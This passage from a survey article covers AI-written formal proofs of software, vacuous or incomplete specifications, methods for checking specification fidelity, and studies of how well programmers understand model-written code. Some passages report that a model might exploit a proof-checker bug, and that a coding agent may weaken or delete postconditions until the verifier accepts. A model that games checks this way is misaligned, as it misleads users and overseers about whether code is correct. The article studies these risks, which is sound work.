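Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, which are much harder to model than RISC-V ones. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began work on x86 in September 2026 and had a Lean proof about a complete run of an x86 Linux program by the end of October. Leip believes it is the first published proof to cover such a program, including glibc, from start to exit.

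Much of the difficulty comes from code that runs before the program's own first line. While starting up, the C library glibc compares two strings, using a version of its comparison function optimized for the processor. On the machine Zellic modelled, that version has 316 instructions with 45 jumps. The equivalent function in musl, the simpler C library Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V.

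Zellic's theorem covers every run, but it allows a crash during start-up and specifies how a run must end only if the run gets past that point. It also assumes one processor model and a Linux kernel that never refuses certain memory requests. The theorem shows that such proofs are feasible on x86, but because of these conditions it is not yet a guarantee for everyday software.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uses agents to write proofs about a whole operating system kernel, xv6, which MIT wrote for teaching. Unlike the programs in the other projects, xv6 runs on several processor cores at once, so the proof has to cover every order in which the cores' actions could interleave. Over 102 days, agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq and found 11 bugs in the kernel. One theorem is that if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only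 "hello world" in response, barring crashes and other errors. The theorem covers the kernel and the programs involved, but a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it.

### What the proofs still take on trust

The trusted base of a verification result is everything that must be right, without itself being proved, for the result to hold. Proving machine code removes the compiler and the language's runtime from it. These parts remain:

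| Project | Trusted specification | Trusted model | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | The fuzz tests, and the theorem that each ends normally | RISC-V and single-threaded Linux programs | Rocq |
| DeepMind | The approved Lean specifications for Signal | 64-bit ARM | Lean |
| Zellic and V12 | The theorem and its assumptions about start-up, processor and kernel | 64-bit x86 and single-threaded Linux programs | Lean |
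| xv6 | The theorems about the kernel and console | RISC-V, including several cores and devices | Rocq |

The definitions can be long, but reviewers need to read only those that the theorem statements depend on. In the xv6 project, the researchers used a Rocq command to list them all. A mistake in a definition that appears only inside a proof does no harm, because the checker still confirms that the proof establishes the theorem.

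Formal models of processors can be wrong. While verifying xv6, the researchers found a bug in the formal model of RISC-V and another in the tool that translates such models into Lean. A proof based on a faulty model may not hold for the real processor. Running the same instructions on the model and on another implementation, as the xv6 project did, can reveal some of these mistakes.

Proof checkers have bugs as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. A model under pressure to produce proofs might find such a bug by accident and use it, so important proofs are worth rechecking with a separately written checker.

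Thompson's attack also remains possible through the OCaml compiler, which Lim and colleagues include in Anthropic and Theorem's trusted base because it compiles Rocq. A compromised OCaml compiler could produce a version of Rocq that accepts false proofs. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a defence in the 2000s. Someone compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final program is bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler matches its source, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same attack. One such check would protect every proof that Rocq verifies, whereas checking each application's compiler would protect only that application.

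### From existing code to new code

Apart from the Python interpreter, these projects mostly verified code written by people, who had also supplied much of what the theorems needed. OSS-Fuzz libraries came with fuzz tests, zlib had a published standard, and cryptographers had spent years defining what Signal's protocol should guarantee. A program that a model has just written from a short request has none of these. The model could also write a fuzz test, but its test would determine how much of the program the theorem covers, and theorems are easiest to prove about tests that do very little.

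An advantage of new code is that an agent can choose a design that is easy to prove correct, as some did in the *Vero* benchmark. Agents can also work without a conventional programming language. The security firm zkSecurity describes an experiment in which Claude Code writes RISC-V assembly itself, rather than compiling it from Rust or C, and proves it correct in Lean. These programs run inside systems that publish cryptographic evidence of a computation but little else, so finding the cause of a bug afterwards may be impossible.

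Machine-code proofs also make it less important who wrote the compiler. The C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote could introduce errors into a program, but a proof about the resulting machine code would not depend on the compiler being correct.

New code also tends to change often, and a theorem about machine code applies to one exact sequence of bytes. Changing a line of source or updating the compiler can produce different bytes and require a new proof. Lim and colleagues expect agents to repair proofs as a library changes, but they list token use as one of the remaining problems. Repeated proof repair is easier to justify for a compression library that millions of programs share than for an application whose developers rewrite it several times a day.

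## Whether the specification says what was meant

Proofs have become cheap. Serbanuta and colleagues spent $1,792 on having Claude Opus 5.5 prove all 1,325 theorems about the programs in *VeriContest*, and a recorded $643 when a cheaper model tried each theorem first. GPT-5.5's results on the same benchmark showed that good specifications are harder to get, and a proof checker can't distinguish an adequate specification from a useless one.

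The full specification of `maximum` requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list and to be one of those numbers. Suppose the lists contain prices, so no number is negative, and a model specifies only that the result must not be negative either. Vempaty and colleagues use an example like this, and the following Dafny program meets the weakened specification:

```
method Maximum(values: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
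  requires |values| >= 1
  ensures best >= 0
{
  best := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts the program even though the program returns 0 for every list, including [5, 3, 7]. The proof is vacuous, meaning that it is valid but proves a statement too weak to guarantee anything useful about the program.

### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it doesn't reject correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. For lists of prices, "the result is not negative" is sound but far from complete. For lists that can contain negative numbers, it is also unsound, because it rejects −3, the right answer for [−5, −3].

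Checking these properties for every input would require a perfect specification to compare with, and anyone who had one wouldn't need the check. Lahiri describes a way to estimate them from tests, each of which pairs an input with its right output. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts every right output. To measure completeness, a program replaces the right outputs with wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects:

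completeness = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried

For example, the right output for [5, 3, 7] is 7. If the wrong outputs are −1, 0, 5 and 8, four possible postconditions score as follows:

| Postcondition | Wrong outputs accepted | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The result is not negative | 0, 5, 8 | 1/4 |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | 8 | 3/4 |
| The result is in the list | 5 | 3/4 |
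| The result is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | None | 4/4 |

All four accept 7, so they are all sound on this test. The measurement doesn't need a program, so a user can reject a bad specification before anyone writes code for it.

The completeness score depends heavily on which wrong outputs the test includes. If the only wrong output were −1, the specification "the result is not negative" would score 100%. Lahiri therefore argues that the wrong outputs should resemble mistakes that people and models make. The right outputs also have to come from someone who knows what the user meant, because a specification based on a misreading gets a perfect score if the tests are based on the same misreading.

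### A specification that the empty list satisfies

In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two arrays, a and b, have in common. It required that the result contain no repeats and that, for every x:

x ∈ result ⇒ x ∈ a and x ∈ b

For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3], but the empty list also meets both requirements, because the rule restricts only the elements in the result and an empty list has none. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore pass verification. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ repairs the specification, because every element found in both arrays must then be in the result.

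Expert reviewers had labelled the faulty version "strong". The automated check found three specifications in the same collection that the experts had mislabelled, and two that were inconsistent because of copy-paste errors. Incompleteness is easy to miss in review because everything the specification states is true of the right answer, so the reviewer has to notice what it leaves out.

A precondition can also make a proof vacuous. If the precondition for `maximum` required the list to be in ascending order, a program that returned the last element would verify. If no input could satisfy the precondition, any program would verify. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. A model called Kimina had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). Kimina declared x to be a natural number,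 but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem covers no cases and the false claim becomes provable.

Xie and colleagues guard against this in *VeriContest* by comparing a model's precondition P′ with a reference precondition P in both directions:

P ⇒ P′ and P′ ⇒ P

The first formula fails if the model excluded valid inputs, and the second fails if it admitted invalid ones.

### What "verified" meant in two pipelines

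Vempaty and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports verified code check more than whether the verifier accepted it. Their November 2026 paper separates three checks:

- **Acceptance:** the verifier accepts the program.
- **Binding:** at least one postcondition refers to a predicate or function defined in the separate specification file.
- **Fidelity:** the specification matches the request, as far as tests can show.

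Vempaty and colleagues first applied the binding check to a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and translates it into Python. They reproduced the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a standard Python benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one tied to the separate specification. On two harder benchmarks, that share was also below 3%.

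Without a postcondition, Dafny still proves that a program stops and never reads past the end of a list, but not that its answers are right. Of the 1,640 programs, 92.6% passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, but only 77.4% passed a stricter set. Dafny rejected just 15, so at least 355 of the programs it accepted failed the stricter tests.

The 1.9% figure overstates the problem somewhat, because the binding check looks only at names. A postcondition such as "the result is twice x" fails the check if it is written directly next to the code, even if it is exactly what the user wanted. The check can err the other way too, since it passes a predicate called `MaxCorrect` that is defined as "true". The prompt probably also explains much of the result, because the model mostly imitated its worked example. That example, copied from the original pipeline, had no postcondition, only a list of expected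 outputs that Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of summarizing such a pipeline by its acceptance rate, not the pipeline itself.

The study's own seven-agent pipeline discards any component that fails the binding check. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on the LeetCode problems from *VeriContest*. These failures could come from weak specifications or from mistakes in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the software that runs the tests, or the tests themselves. The study doesn't separate these causes.

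Only 535 (41%) of the 1,316 LeetCode programs that verified and also passed the hidden tests had specifications that passed the fidelity checks. Some of the others may have failed only because their preconditions differed from the reference ones. Still, the pipeline often wrote a correct program and proved it against an inadequate specification. Such a proof gives little protection when somebody later changes the code, because a broken version might satisfy the same specification.

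### Running a postcondition on wrong answers

The fidelity check that Vempaty and colleagues used for postconditions is Post2Exe, which Xie and colleagues built for *VeriContest*. It turns the estimate of completeness into a routine procedure:

1. A model writes a program that generates valid inputs, and a trusted solution computes the right output for each. There are about 246 such pairs per problem.
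2. A model writes five plausible but flawed versions of the solution, and a standard tool makes further small changes to the code. Running these versions produces wrong outputs. If there are still too few, a script alters right outputs directly. A typical problem ends up with about 2,600 wrong outputs.
3. Post2Exe translates the postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false.
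4. That program runs on all the pairs. If it rejects a right output, the postcondition is unsound. If it accepts a wrong one, the postcondition is incomplete.

One problem is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return [−1, −1] if the number isn't there. The original postcondition didn't require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted [−9, −8]. Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete postconditions in this way, although people had already reviewed the specifications.

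Post2Exe could translate 85% of the benchmark's postconditions. The rest included statements about infinitely many values, such as "no integer has this property", which a program can't check one value at a time. Serbanuta and colleagues ran into similar limits when they used the same tests to check that they had restated the specifications correctly for Lean. The tests settled 658 of the 1,007 cases. An agent reviewed the others, individually or by sampling, and found no mistakes.

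A bigger limitation is that the method needs a trusted solution, which competitive-programming problems have but new requests usually lack. The user could instead supply a few correct outputs, for instance by approving tests as in TiCoder, and a model could still generate the wrong outputs.

### Writing the specification in two languages

When nobody can supply correct answers, a developer might generate many specifications and keep the most common one. This fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the failure with the function `can_arrange`, which returns the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the answer is 1, counting from 0.

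Only five of 30 specifications from the model Qwen3.6-Flash were right. Eight had the same mistake of allowing −1 even when a suitable position exists. A majority vote would choose this mistaken version, and a program that doesn't check position 1 could then return −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] and still pass.

The method that Dai and colleagues published in October 2026 tries to make such agreement less likely:

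1. The model writes ten candidate specifications in a standard logical notation.
2. An algorithm cuts the candidates into fragments and builds two small languages from them. Both languages can express every candidate, but the parts of a candidate fit together differently in each. For "if p then q", one language might offer "if p then …" as a single building block, while the other offers "if … then …", "p" and "q" separately.
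3. The model writes ten new specifications of the same request in each language.
4. A solver compares the results. The method accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

The model can't copy a specification's structure from one language to the other, so it has to work out again how to express the request. For `can_arrange`, the specifications that survived were correct.

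The share of accepted specifications that were both sound and complete was about 23 percentage points higher than with majority voting across two benchmarks and three model settings, though the margin of error runs from 8 to 38 points. (Dai and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the other way round.) The method also gives no answer much more often, which is better if the alternative is a proof of the wrong statement. It accepted a specification for 30% of the tasks in an extended version of HumanEval and 9% of the harder tasks in LiveCodeBench, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. But the first candidates included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, so voting must have accepted many wrong ones.

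Using two languages reduced shared mistakes but didn't eliminate them. On the extended HumanEval, two wrong specifications were equivalent 25% of the time when the model wrote both in the standard notation, and 22% of the time when it wrote one in each language. On LiveCodeBench the rate fell from 10% to 6%. Both languages come from the same first candidates, which may explain the modest improvement. The experiments also used small models, and stronger ones would probably start with more correct candidates.

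Disagreement between the languages can reveal an ambiguous request. One HumanEval task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but the description doesn't cover the case where the word to look for is empty. In the standard notation, 13 of 22 usable specifications required the answer "true" for that case and two required "false". In one of the new languages, all ten required "true", and in the other, eight of ten required "false". Computation can't determine which answer the user meant, so somebody has to ask the user, who can answer in a few seconds.

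### How well programmers judge assertions

Asking the user works only if people can recognize a wrong specification. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and a postcondition that a model had written as a Python assertion. The researchers told participants to assume the code was right and asked them whether the assertion described it correctly. An assertion counted as correct if it never rejected a right output, so the experiment mainly measured how well people judge soundness.

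Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases. At these rates, if half of a model's assertions were wrong, an assertion that a programmer approved would be right only about 59% of the time. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who did well.

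The largest difference was for a function that returns the sorted common elements of two lists, without repeats. The incorrect assertion requires the result to match a list of every entry in the first list that is also in the second, including repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of participants noticed that it was wrong, while 92% approved the correct assertion, which requires every returned element to be in both lists and the result to be sorted without repeats. Those who approved it were right that it never rejects a correct answer, but it also always accepts an empty list, as in Lahiri's example.

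Participants also rated how completely each assertion described the function. Assertions that could catch more bugs tended to get higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.18. This suggests that people can barely tell stronger specifications from weaker ones, although Kaufman and Murali take it as a sign that they can.

Some assertions came with an English comment explaining them. Comments didn't improve accuracy overall, even when they matched the assertion exactly. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants were more confident than with no comment but were right less often (54% of the time, compared with 63%), although the difference in accuracy may be due to chance. So a tool that translates formal specifications into English for the user to approve could easily make things worse.

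Concrete examples look more promising. Ten further programmers explained their reasoning aloud, and when they judged an assertion wrong, they had usually worked through an input and output it would reject. Participants in the TiCoder study also did well when they only had to accept or reject a proposed output. A tool could therefore look for a strange output that the specification allows, such as an empty list of common elements, and ask the user whether it is acceptable.

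The experiment used assertions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and only functions for which those models had written at least one wrong assertion, so it doesn't show how often current models write wrong ones. Participants were also judging somebody else's function, and people who know what they wanted might do better. Using another model as the judge isn't a complete solution either, since Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus specifications in which model judges missed a quarter of the failures.

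### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists were arguing about what program proofs can show long before models could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that verification would fail because nobody would read the proofs. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after others have read the proof, retold it, used it and connected it to other results, which also brings mistakes to light. Nobody would do this for a program proof, they argued, because it is long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED", and they thought this would never happen with real software.

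Many programs have since been formally verified, including seL4, CompCert and compiled libraries with proofs of 600,000 lines. A proof checker can replace human readers for finding invalid steps, but it doesn't replace the mathematician who notices while reading a proof that the theorem isn't worth proving.

The 1979 paper's objections about specifications have held up better. A request is informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other can't be formal. De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that a proof that code matches its specification is valuable only if the two were derived independently. In practice, programmers revise each in light of the other. A coding agent that writes both and keeps revising until the verifier accepts the result takes this to an extreme. If it can't prove that `maximum` returns a number from the list, it can repair the invariant or delete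 that part of the postcondition.

Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The French national railway's payroll, for instance, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Pomerantz, Glazer and others, 1979), a set of readers' letters, Joshua Turner added that a specification written for a machine is in effect another program, with the same kinds of errors. A verifier can show only that the program and the specification agree.

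Another reader, Richard Hill, had worked on statistical software for ten years. In his experience, adequate testing found the serious coding errors, and they were usually easy to fix. Fixing errors in the specification often meant rewriting the system. Neither tests nor proofs could find those errors, because the program did what the specification required. He concluded that programmers needed ways to avoid wrong specifications much more urgently than ways to prove programs correct.

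The computer scientist Leslie Lamport defended proof, writing that programmers who could only test were like geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by trying it on diagrams. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he wrote that the 1979 paper made excellent observations but presented a false choice between engineering without verification and a naive faith in verification. Lamport's view that proof is the best way to establish a theorem is compatible with Hill's point that the theorem may be the wrong one.

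In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accepted that proofs and programs are social products. They saw no conflict between this and formal verification, which they thought should make collaboration easier.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical machine. No proof can guarantee what a machine will do, since a chip may be faulty or lose power. Ten verification researchers, including Nancy Leveson, replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) that nobody in their field promised such a guarantee. Fetzer answered that some of its leading figures had. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive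 but can't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but isn't conclusive. Given that distinction, the two sides disagreed mainly about what the field had promised. The field's results are relative in Fetzer's sense, because they depend on a trusted base that includes a model of the processor.

In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) offered a refutation, a few lines long, of the claim that it is impossible to verify a program. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, including one running on a real machine, and the proof takes a single step. This refutes the literal claim, but only with a vacuous proof.

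### The same dispute in 2026

In September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification responded to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize one of the company's software toolkits, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus agree that this is an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct. A formal version written by a model may differ from the real program, and the theorem may not express what anyone wanted.

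Both problems occur in practice. When researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced a specification from the appendix of a well-known paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored almost 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real system. In a study of graduate-level mathematics, 89.5% of the Lean statements an agent produced compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

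Engineers can largely solve the first problem. A conventional translator can produce the formal version by fixed rules, so repairing one faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it. Differential testing against the real program will also expose many mistakes in the formal version, but neither method helps if the theorem itself is wrong.

Keles wants people to stop describing software as "formally verified" and instead name the properties they proved. When researchers called CompCert a verified compiler, others could reasonably assume that the theorem was worth having, because the work took years, went through peer review and put the researchers' reputations at stake. Even then, the verified systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, to far more than reviewers can examine.

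He trusts a bug report more readily than a claim of verification, because a bug report describes one failure that a person can reproduce, while a proof covers every case and depends on all its definitions being right. He also doubts that every part of a program has a definition of "correct". A database can have a fairly exact one, but whether a user interface is correct depends on taste and on what its users want. Developers can still prove specific properties of an interface, for example that pressing a button twice doesn't charge a customer twice, but they can't prove that it is the interface people wanted.

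## How well people understand code that models wrote

A proof checker can verify a program that nobody understands, but a programmer who has to repair or extend it needs to know how it works. Program comprehension is a person's ability to work out what code does and why, well enough for the task. Programmers used to gain much of this understanding by writing the code themselves. Several recent experiments measure how much understanding they gain when a model writes the code.

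### Four ways to measure understanding

The function `drop_repeated` keeps each value whose count in the list is exactly 1. To test whether a programmer understands it, a researcher could plant an error (a mutation), such as changing the 1 to a 2, and see whether the programmer notices. The researcher could also ask what the function returns for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], ask the programmer to change the function to keep one copy of each repeated number, or ask them to rate their understanding from 1 to 5.

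Each method has a weakness. Someone who typed the 1 may spot the 2 from memory, without thinking about what the function does. A quiz also partly tests memory if the code is hidden, and may be easy for anyone who reads code well if the code is in view. Success at changing a program depends on how good the original program was.

Self-ratings are easy to collect, but people don't notice every change in their own work. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' activity logs with survey answers. The respondents said AI made them more productive and noticed little other change, although the logs showed that the way developers worked had changed.

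### Finding errors planted in one's own code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) planted errors in code that people had just produced. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone, wrote another with a chat model, and read the description of a third task without solving it. The tasks were to remove the final line break from a text, convert percentages to grades, and calculate invoices. The researchers used a crossover design and varied which task went with which condition.

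Participants weren't told that a comprehension test was coming, because people who expect one may study the code more closely. After each participant's two methods had passed a set of tests, an experimenter planted four errors in each method, such as a plus changed to a minus. The experimenter also gave participants a ready-made solution to the third task with five errors in it.

| | Self-written code | Code written with the model | Unseen code |
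|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, adjusted for skill, task and order | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked lines that contained no error | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People searched their own code 20% faster than code they had written with the model, and found 11% more of the errors. For every three people who searched model-assisted code, about one extra error was missed. The adjusted time per error was 22% lower for self-written code, but the uncertainty ranges from 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be very small. Participants said they recognized 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the model-assisted code.

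The difference between model-assisted and unseen code was much larger. Participants took about twice as long to find an error in unseen code, so people evidently learn a good deal by prompting a model and fitting its answers together. Some of what they learned was probably about the problem rather than the code, since they had only read a description of the third task.

Participants also programmed faster with the model, taking about 14 and a half minutes instead of nearly 25. Searching the resulting code for errors took only 30 seconds longer. For methods this small, the model saved far more time than participants lost to weaker understanding, although they also missed more errors.

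Oertel and colleagues found that participants who relied heavily on the model were slower to find errors. This held both for those whose final programs contained more of the model's answers and for those who copied more of the task description into their prompts. For participants who did both, the slowdown was larger than the two effects added together. The analysis was unplanned, and people who were less interested in the task may have both copied more and searched less carefully. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, including one who described being done once the tests passed.

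People who rated their own understanding higher found errors faster, but 18 of 33 participants gave the same rating to both of their programs. Another participant said that human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unseen code as an example, but a model had written that code too.

The experiment tested people's understanding of single methods shortly after they had produced them. Participants used Qwen3-32B, a small model that ran on the researchers' own hardware with its reasoning mode switched off. In ten trial runs, it never solved the grading task on the first attempt. Participants therefore had to correct its work, which probably taught them something about the code. A current coding agent would have solved all three tasks without their help. However, a better model might write code closer to what developers expect and therefore easier to follow.

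### Quizzes about larger programs and a new library

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues set larger tasks, such as adding features to a Snake game. Each of the 69 participants, including 14 professional developers, did one task with AI tools and one without, and had up to 75 minutes per task. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote questions about each person's code, such as where the code performed a certain step or why the person had chosen an approach. The researchers removed trivial or unclear questions. Participants could look at their code while answering.

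With AI, the median score for completing the task rose from 35 to 84 out of 100, but the median share of questions answered correctly fell from 100% to 87.5%. After adjustment for experience, program length and other factors, using AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points. The drop in correct answers was largest on the tasks where AI helped most. On one task, writing tests for a program that manages a list of movies, people who used AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those who didn't. Only 12 people did that task, so the exact figures are unreliable.

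In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 computer science students three short tasks in C, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and then quizzed them with the code hidden. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programming and 41% on the quiz, while the other group scored 69% and 53%. Two days later the quiz scores were 39% and 52%, so the ChatGPT group had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. By then, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line of their own code, compared with 4% of the other group. Programmers rarely need to recite code, though. Some of the difference may also reflect less time with the code, since the ChatGPT group spent 16 minutes on the tasks and the other group spent 24.

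*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learned the library they were using, not whether they understood their own programs. Fifty-two developers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

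The average quiz score was 50% with AI and 67% without, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent many minutes composing questions. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, which supported the research, describes them as mostly junior. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience.

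The groups differed most on questions about debugging and least on questions about reading code. PPC Land reports that developers without AI ran into an average of three errors each, compared with one in the AI group. Working through those errors unaided plausibly made them better at debugging. Someone with a low quiz score may still have understood the two short programs, but a person who doesn't know how Trio works will have trouble judging the next program a model writes with it.

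### Agents that edit the code directly

A chat assistant leaves the user to copy, adapt and combine its answers, while a coding agent edits the files itself. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by having 54 students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent, and the others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time, so they had to write or assemble the program themselves.

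The students with the agent finished faster and built more accurate games. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations below the chatbot group, a gap at which a typical chatbot user would outscore nearly four in five agent users. The agent group did worse on every type of question except one, predicting the effect of changing a given piece of code, which is arguably the most useful of the four skills for maintaining a program.

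Next, the students had 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, and everyone had to use the chatbot. Those who had used the agent earlier did about as well as the others. They started with better programs but understood them less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Among students whose first programs were equally accurate, those who had used the chatbot to write them did better. A study that measured only this final task would have missed that the agent users understood their programs less.

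With the agent, students who did poorly on an initial web programming quiz built games as accurate as those of stronger students, but they still understood their code less well. Students in the agent group recognized that they understood less, but most preferred the agent anyway.

### Why some studies find no difference

In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, Qiao and Haque (2025) had graduate students add features to an existing codebase with and without GitHub Copilot. The students worked faster with Copilot but understood the codebase no better or worse. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major differences in comprehension between people who did and didn't use AI.

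Both studies were small, with 15 participants in the latest version of the Copilot study and 21 in Alakmeh's. A trial that splits 21 people into two groups would detect an effect as large as the one in Shen and Tamkin's trial only about a third of the time. Finding no difference in such a trial is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The task probably matters too. The students in the Copilot study were working on somebody else's codebase, so they had to read unfamiliar code with or without Copilot, and using it didn't deprive them of knowledge they would have gained by writing that code. Undergraduates in the study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues also lost little, averaging 82% on the questions with AI and 85% without. Many of them had tasks that dictated most of the design, which left few decisions for the AI to make.

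An average can also hide large differences between people. In Alakmeh's study, participants who let the AI lead did well only while they had access to it, and struggled with questions about the code. In the Copilot study, participants who frequently checked the results understood the codebase better. The effect of AI on understanding seems to depend on how much thinking a person hands over to it, which varies with the tool as well as the person.

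All these experiments used programs short enough for one person to read in one sitting. Several of Oertel's participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task, which seems likely, because nobody can remember thousands of lines of generated code.

### Is the code itself harder to read?

The way models write could also make their code hard to understand, but the evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. In a randomized trial, GitHub found that code written with Copilot was more readable and concise than code written without it. However, GitHub sells Copilot, and the trial tested a much earlier generation of models that completed code as people typed.

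*AI-assisted programming may decrease the productivity of experienced developers* found that output in open-source projects rose after Copilot's introduction, mainly because less experienced contributors wrote more, but that the code also needed more rework. Some of that rework could be due to the contributors' inexperience rather than to Copilot.

In the study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, programs written with AI were usually longer, but they also did more of what the task required. Agents sometimes add things that nobody requested, as when one styled a student's game board in Balepur and colleagues' experiment. These results don't establish that models write longer or more repetitive code than people do for the same job.

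Length seems to matter to readers. Among the students who used the agent, those who ended up with fewer lines of JavaScript and a smaller share of comments understood their code better. This is only a correlation, and some students said comments had helped them find where to add features. Short code can also be obscure. `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` is shorter than a loop, but to understand it a reader has to know that a Python dictionary stores each key once and keeps the keys in the order they were added.

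### Reviewing more code, in larger changes

Even clear code takes time to review, and there is now more code to review. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a report on more than 500 developers, who merged 27.2% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) on average. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* gives figures from CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code. Across 28 million runs, activity rose 59%, but the median team's activity on the main branch (the version that others build on) fell 7%. Slow review could explain that drop, but so could failing code, since the share of successful builds fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

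Large code changes were hard to review even before models wrote them. In a 2006 study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, reviewers found fewer faults per line as changes grew, and the study recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time. An agent can write more than that in minutes. Splitting its work into smaller changes makes each one easier to review but doesn't reduce the total amount of reading.

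*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 others at work. Checking the code took up much of the time that generating it had saved. Of the survey respondents, 99.1% said they had at some point accepted AI-written code with a subtle bug, and 93.1% said AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. These answers don't show how often either happens, and most programmers have probably accepted subtle bugs from human colleagues too.

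Developers who said they read code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs. Seniority didn't predict who understood the code. People understood it better if they had written it or if it followed their team's conventions. A team can instruct an agent to follow its conventions, which might help people understand code that none of them wrote.

### Asking the model questions

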